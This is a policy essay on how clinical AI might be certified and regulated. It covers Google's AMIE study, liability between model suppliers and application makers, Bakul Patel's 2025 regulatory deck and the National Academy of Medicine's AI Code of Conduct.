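Supervised use should be better evidence than any exam, and Google has put its conversational system AMIE through something like the first weeks of a residency. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE chatted by text with patients before their urgent care visits at a primary care clinic, and the clinician then received a summary and the transcript. Google announced in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) that the results had since appeared in *The Lancet*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*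 (2026) reports that physicians watched all 98 chats and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

That is a good start, but no stops in 98 chats is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 stops in a million chats. A residency could rule out rare and serious errors only if it covered many thousands of patients, and good results in one clinic might not carry over to the next. Bergman likewise concluded from a sepsis model sold by the records company Epic that a vendor's positive reports do not guarantee that a tool will work on a hospital's own patients.

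Exams and supervision are therefore both worth having. An exam can easily exclude a model that does not know enough medicine, but only large-scale supervised use in several places can show whether a model that knows enough is safe.

### Millions of patients, new versions and no personal liability

If the blood pressure assistant misunderstands one drug, it may give the same bad advice to everyone who asks about it, whereas a careless doctor can harm only her own patients. Scale also has advantages, since a company can pool reports from all those patients to find a rare error and then correct every copy of the software at once. But scale makes decertification much harder to use. When a board suspends a doctor, her colleagues can take over her patients. If it suspended an assistant that thousands of clinics relied on, they would all lose it on the same day, so the board would come under great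 pressure to leave a faulty product in service.

Certification assumes that the thing certified stays roughly the same, so new versions of a model are a problem. A doctor changes little in the month after she passes her exams, but a new version of a model may be better on average and worse at one particular task. The annual retest that Bressman and colleagues propose could come months after such a change. Boards could require a new exam for every version, since software can take exams quickly and cheaply, but they could not repeat a long residency every few months. The most likely solution is a short period of extra supervision after each major update, although somebody would have to decide which updates are major. Patel faced the same difficulty over the meaning of "significant change" when he was at the FDA.

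It is also unclear what the license should cover. The same base model might power the blood pressure assistant and a tool that drafts hospital letters, with different instructions and safeguards. Bergman argued that clinical risk arises where people deploy a model, and criticized the federal government's proposed review of frontier models for assessing only the model. That argument counts against relying on a core license for the base model, though the local approvals in Bressman's plan would account for some of the differences between uses.

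The analogy is weakest on liability. Doctors have reason to avoid giving reckless advice because they can be sued and lose their license and income. These penalties can't deter software, so they have to apply to the people who make or use it. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for higher-risk functions and for models with restricted licenses, and would shift liability to the developer as a model gained autonomy in lower-risk work. Dattani notes that clear rules of this kind could allow an AI insurance market to develop.

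The rule could also encourage a developer to limit its own liability by keeping its product officially under supervision, even if the supervisor had two seconds for each answer. The pharmacist would then carry the legal risk for 10,000 answers a day that she had no time to read. To avoid this, a licensing law would have to make developers share liability whenever they sell a product for use at a volume no clinician could realistically check.

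## How he would divide duties between companies and regulators

Patel's 2025 deck, *Approaches for AI/GenAI in Healthcare*, covers products in which one company supplies a general AI model and another builds a medical tool on it. He almost certainly prepared it for Japan's fifth SaMD forum on 12 September 2025, seven months after his online talk at a sub-forum in the same series. The deck does not name the event, but the institute that hosts the deck numbers it tenth in a set of handouts. The first handout, *SaMDの特性に応じた早期実用化促進に向けた行政の取組み* (Nomura, 2025), gives the forum's name and date.

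Japanese ministries started these forums in fiscal year 2021 so that industry, academia and government could exchange views on medical software, according to a presentation by the health ministry and the device regulator (MHLW/PMDA, 2025). Nomura, who heads the ministry's device evaluation division, listed open questions from the February meeting, including how to define and evaluate generative AI devices.

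### The model and the application

Patel separates the general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini, from the application a company builds on it. He compares them on four points.

| | General-purpose model | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Broad, diverse training data that is hard to bring under one set of rules | Rules for the data used in that application |
| Transparency | A "black box" whose outputs are hard to explain | Can be easier to explain for a specific use |
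| Security and privacy | Security of the whole model, including cloud technology and certificates | Controls at the customer's end, plus reliance on the model's security |
| Monitoring | Overall performance on global benchmarks such as MedQA, a set of medical exam questions | Changes in real-world performance in that application |

This split makes sense because only the application has a definite medical use, so only its maker can say which patients it is for and which errors would be dangerous. A model supplier may not know that a customer is using its model to draft discharge letters.

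But the split leaves the application company with most of the hard work. In the rows on data and transparency, Patel explains why the model is difficult to govern but does not say what the supplier should do about it. In the row on monitoring, the supplier tracks benchmark scores while the application company looks for problems in actual care.

### An error that starts in the model

Suppose a small company sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge summaries, using a model it rents from a large supplier. The supplier releases a new version that scores higher on MedQA but is slightly more likely to list a drug that doctors stopped during the patient's stay. A busy doctor signs a summary telling a patient to keep taking his old blood thinner along with a new one, and the patient has a serious bleed.

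The supplier's benchmark would probably miss this fault, because exam questions do not test whether a model copies a medication list correctly. The tool's maker could have found it by running a few hundred old cases through the new version, if the supplier had announced the change and kept the old version available. The hospital could have compared a sample of summaries with its prescribing records. The doctor was the last person who could catch the error, but probably had the least time to check for it.

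Patel does not say who should be responsible for the man's injury. He names accountability and liability among the major challenges and asks for "clear and differentiated obligations" for each actor without assigning them. Under the FDA staff's comparison with off-the-shelf software, the tool's maker would be responsible if the tool were a device. This is simple for the regulator but hard on a small company that cannot inspect or repair the model. It also gives the model's supplier little reason to look for faults that appear only in its customers' products.

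A fairer rule would hold each company responsible for the errors it was best placed to prevent. The supplier would have to announce new versions, disclose known weaknesses and pass each customer's error reports on to the others. If it knew about the medication fault and kept quiet, it would share the liability. If the supplier had given proper warning and the tool's maker had skipped the tests, the maker would bear most of the liability.

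Patel recommends model cards, which describe how a company developed a model, along with the model's training and evaluation data, results, intended use and known limitations. But a card written at release cannot include a fault that a hospital discovers six months later unless someone tells the supplier and the supplier updates the card.

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, has shown how this can work. Its chief medical officer, Andrew Bindman, described the case in a webinar reported in Healthcare Innovation's *AI Code of Conduct Addresses Patient Engagement, Performance Monitoring* (2025). Clinicians noticed that an AI note-taking tool performed inconsistently in non-English visits. Kaiser tested the tool and found problems, so it stopped using the tool for those visits and had the vendor fix it. A small rural hospital might hear the same complaints from its clinicians but have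 nobody to run the tests.

### The Call to Action

Patel ends his 2025 deck with recommendations to governments under the headings "Focused", "Aligned" and "Balanced". The first recommendation is to regulate "real-world effects, not scientific progress". A government would let a laboratory train a model that can read X-rays, and step in when somebody used it to diagnose patients. He also recommends rules that focus on what AI systems produce, and risk-based frameworks centered on use cases. Under such a framework, software that books appointments would face lighter rules than software that recommends chemotherapy, even if both ran on the same model.

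This approach suits health care in one respect, because the danger depends so much on the use. But a single fault in a popular model can reach hundreds of applications at once. If regulators look only at uses, they may investigate the discharge tool, a triage tool and a pharmacy chatbot separately before anyone realizes that all three have the same fault.

Patel suggests a sector-based "hub-and-spoke" structure for regulators that could help with this. Existing regulators such as the FDA would be the spokes, and a central body would coordinate them. The hub could collect reports from all sectors and notice the common fault, but Patel does not say whether it could demand information from a model supplier or order a correction. Without such powers, it could warn the FDA about the model, and the FDA could act against the discharge tool if the tool was a device. The supplier, however, might face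 no regulator.

Patel notes that the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose systems as well as particular uses. South Korea has been more cautious about what it will accept as a device. *生成AI時代のSaMDと規制の在り方* (Shimahara, 2025), another handout from the September forum, reports that the Korean guideline of January 2025 covers medical devices built on large language models for limited purposes, such as drafting reports, and excludes general-purpose generative AI for now. This is close to Patel's focus on uses, but it postpones the question he considers hardest, which is how to handle broad clinical models.

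He also asks governments to make their rules compatible across borders and to look to international standards. This continues his FDA work on SaMD and would spare companies from running slightly different tests for Japanese and US regulators. His other requests, mostly about burdens on companies, are that governments avoid regulatory burdens on research and development, keep transparency requirements "balanced and feasible", and compare AI tools with the human alternatives.

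That last comparison is reasonable, but its result depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. A chatbot that gives mediocre advice may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise wait three weeks to see a doctor, but a bad replacement for a nurse who could have answered the phone. The exemption for research is sound while a model stays in the laboratory, but becomes doubtful once a hospital tries the model on patients and calls the trial research.

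The slide after the Call to Action is titled "Out with the old!" and contains the statement "Traditional methods hinder progress and innovation". This is hard to reconcile with the Call to Action, where Patel wants to fill gaps in regulation and work through sectors. The Call to Action is the more useful guide to his position because a government could carry it out.

### How far this is Google's policy

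Much of the Call to Action was already Google's position, and Patel and his employer agree almost completely on how to organize regulators. In comments to the US Commerce Department in 2023, the company favored a hub-and-spoke approach over a single "Department of AI". In 2024 Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, published seven principles for AI regulation, including focusing on outputs, filling gaps in existing laws and relying on existing agencies with a central source of technical expertise.

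Some of the requests also have little to do with medicine. Patel asks for techniques to identify AI-generated content, and for open data to enable "fair learning", a phrase from the argument over whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. These requests look like part of a company-wide agenda that he brought to a health audience.

The Call to Action does not mention the proposal Patel developed with Blumenthal to oversee clinical AI the way clinicians are overseen. The two proposals could fit together if a national certifying board became one of the spokes, but he does not connect them in the deck. The clinician proposal is therefore better evidence of his own thinking, while the Call to Action is better evidence of Google's.

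### The AI Code of Conduct

Patel has also worked on a voluntary code for health AI with hospitals, researchers, patient advocates and other companies. *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (Adams, Fontaine and colleagues, 2025) lists him as one of three co-leads of its 21-member author group, with Gianrico Farrugia of the Mayo Clinic and Roy Jakobs of the medical technology company Philips. The National Academy of Medicine, a private institution that advises the country on health, published the code in May 2025 without endorsing its conclusions. The academy's announcement, *AI Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (Korsen, 2025), attributes the views in the code to the individual contributors, so the code is neither Patel's personal statement nor Google's policy.

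The group built the code around six commitments: to advance humanity, ensure equity, engage the people affected, improve the well-being of health workers, monitor performance, and innovate and learn. The ten accompanying principles are that health AI should be engaged (attentive to people's needs and goals), safe, effective, equitable, efficient, accessible, transparent, accountable, secure and adaptive.

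The project began with interviews with industry experts and a review of research published from 2018 to 2023 and of guidance from medical societies and governments. In April 2024, Adams, Fontaine and colleagues published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence in Health, Health Care, and Biomedical Science*, for public comment. The vast majority of survey respondents found the draft clear and relevant, but only about half thought it was enough to focus attention and action on the problems they expected, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Code of Conduct Framework* (2025). Working groups then described what each commitment would mean for developers, researchers, health systems, patients and federal agencies.

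The National Academy of Medicine's *Translation of the AI Code of Conduct Framework to Real-World Applications* (2025) turns the commitments into much more specific advice for developers. It says developers should put patients' interests ahead of commercial ones and assess the likely effects of each product. They should disclose where and when they collected their data and which populations it covers, publish performance figures, give patients and clinicians a way to report concerns, and tell users how the product is likely to fail. When an error causes harm during development or early trials, staff should be able to investigate it without fear of retaliation.

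These duties would have helped a good deal with the discharge tool by giving its maker a channel for the hospital's complaints and a plan for correcting or withdrawing the tool. The supplier's position is less clear, because the group defines developers largely as those who build AI for health care. The supplier of a medical model such as Google's MedLM easily fits that definition, but the supplier of a general model that someone else adapts for a hospital may not.

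The code is voluntary, and a company that signed up to it and then ignored it would face no penalty under the code itself. The paper calls the code a "touchstone" for organizations writing their own rules and does not anticipate that the whole industry will adopt it. It does suggest ways for government to give parts of the code more force. Federal agencies could, for instance, require more representative data for training and testing, or make the commitments a condition of access to certain health data for research, but those decisions would be up to the agencies.

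### The case for writing rules with companies

Regulators need information that companies have, such as how often a supplier changes its model, which errors its engineers have already seen and which tests are too easy. Without this information, a regulator could easily write a rule that is expensive to follow and misses the main danger, such as one requiring yearly tests of a model that changes every month.

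Shared standards would also save work. Kevin Johnson of the University of Pennsylvania, who helped write the code, told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) that hospitals, companies and agencies were moving quickly, "but not necessarily in the same direction", which led to duplicated work and unclear accountability. Bindman similarly thought that inconsistent government standards would burden organizations with few resources the most. If every hospital asked the discharge tool's maker for a different safety report, the maker would spend its time on forms, and small hospitals would still struggle to interpret the results.

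Speed is a weaker argument for this code. The group took 13 months to turn the draft into the final version, and it reviewed research only through 2023, so much of that research predated the large language models that Patel worries about. A voluntary group can revise its advice without waiting for Congress, but that only helps if it makes the revisions.

### The case against it

The most serious objection is that companies can influence rules without anyone acting in bad faith. The author group included people from Google, Microsoft, Philips and UnitedHealth Group, alongside academics, a patient advocate and bioethicists. Reassuringly, the funding came from three foundations and the National Institutes of Health. But participants who expect to be subject to rules will prefer flexible ones, and a group that works by agreement is likely to drop whatever its most powerful members cannot accept.

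In the code, the group writes that patients and advocates can push for representatives with a legally enforceable duty of loyalty to patients, and for oversight with "real authority" when industry's interests conflict with safety. This is one of the strongest ideas in the code, but companies make no promise to accept it.

Weak enforcement makes the problem worse, because careful companies pay for testing and careless ones can undercut them. Some of the cost also moves to hospitals. The group wants health systems to monitor AI tools continuously, watch for staff who trust them too readily, and disclose harms. It recognizes that expensive monitoring could restrict AI to large, well-resourced health systems, and advises hospitals to choose tools that are easier to run. This is sensible, but a hospital with no data scientists cannot check a vendor's claim that its tool is easy to monitor. A law,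 unlike a voluntary code, could make the vendor pay for independent checks.

Patel's move from the FDA to Google raises another concern. A former official knows which powers the agency lacks and how its staff think, and he can use that knowledge to help close the gaps or to help his employer benefit from them. Officials who hope for jobs in industry may also be gentler with companies while still in government. Pre-Cert could have benefited Google's affiliates Fitbit and Verily, which is a reason to examine the program's design closely. But it is weak evidence of favoritism, since the FDA chose both companies for the program almost five years before Patel joined Google.

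### What Google stands to gain

Google supplies general models to other companies, so it benefits if most duties fall on application makers. But it also makes health applications, so it would have to meet those duties itself. Nomura lists Fitbit's electrocardiogram app among nine home medical software products approved in Japan, so Patel was probably addressing officials who regulate one of Google's products. Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE and its personal health agent could also become products that need review.

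Parts of the deck also read like a sales presentation. Patel includes customer stories about health care search, treatment planning and nurses' shift handovers. He describes a program in Taiwan in which AI rates people's diabetes risk and a health agent in the national health app offers guidance. Google would find it easier to sell such systems in a country that adopted his recommendations.

Patel's conflict of interest doesn't show that he is wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims against evidence from people who don't share it. Several of his claims pass that check. FDA staff agreed that nobody can test every possible input to a language model, and South Korea's regulators also chose to start from particular uses. His view that the maker of a medical application should monitor how it performs in practice is sound regardless of his employer.

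His claims about burdens on innovation deserve more suspicion, because he gives no evidence in the deck that traditional methods hinder progress, and the FDA's review of UpDoc took only 85 days. His silence on liability also suits a company that supplies models to others. A government could accept his two layers and his focus on uses and still make suppliers pay for harm caused by faults they knew about but did not disclose.
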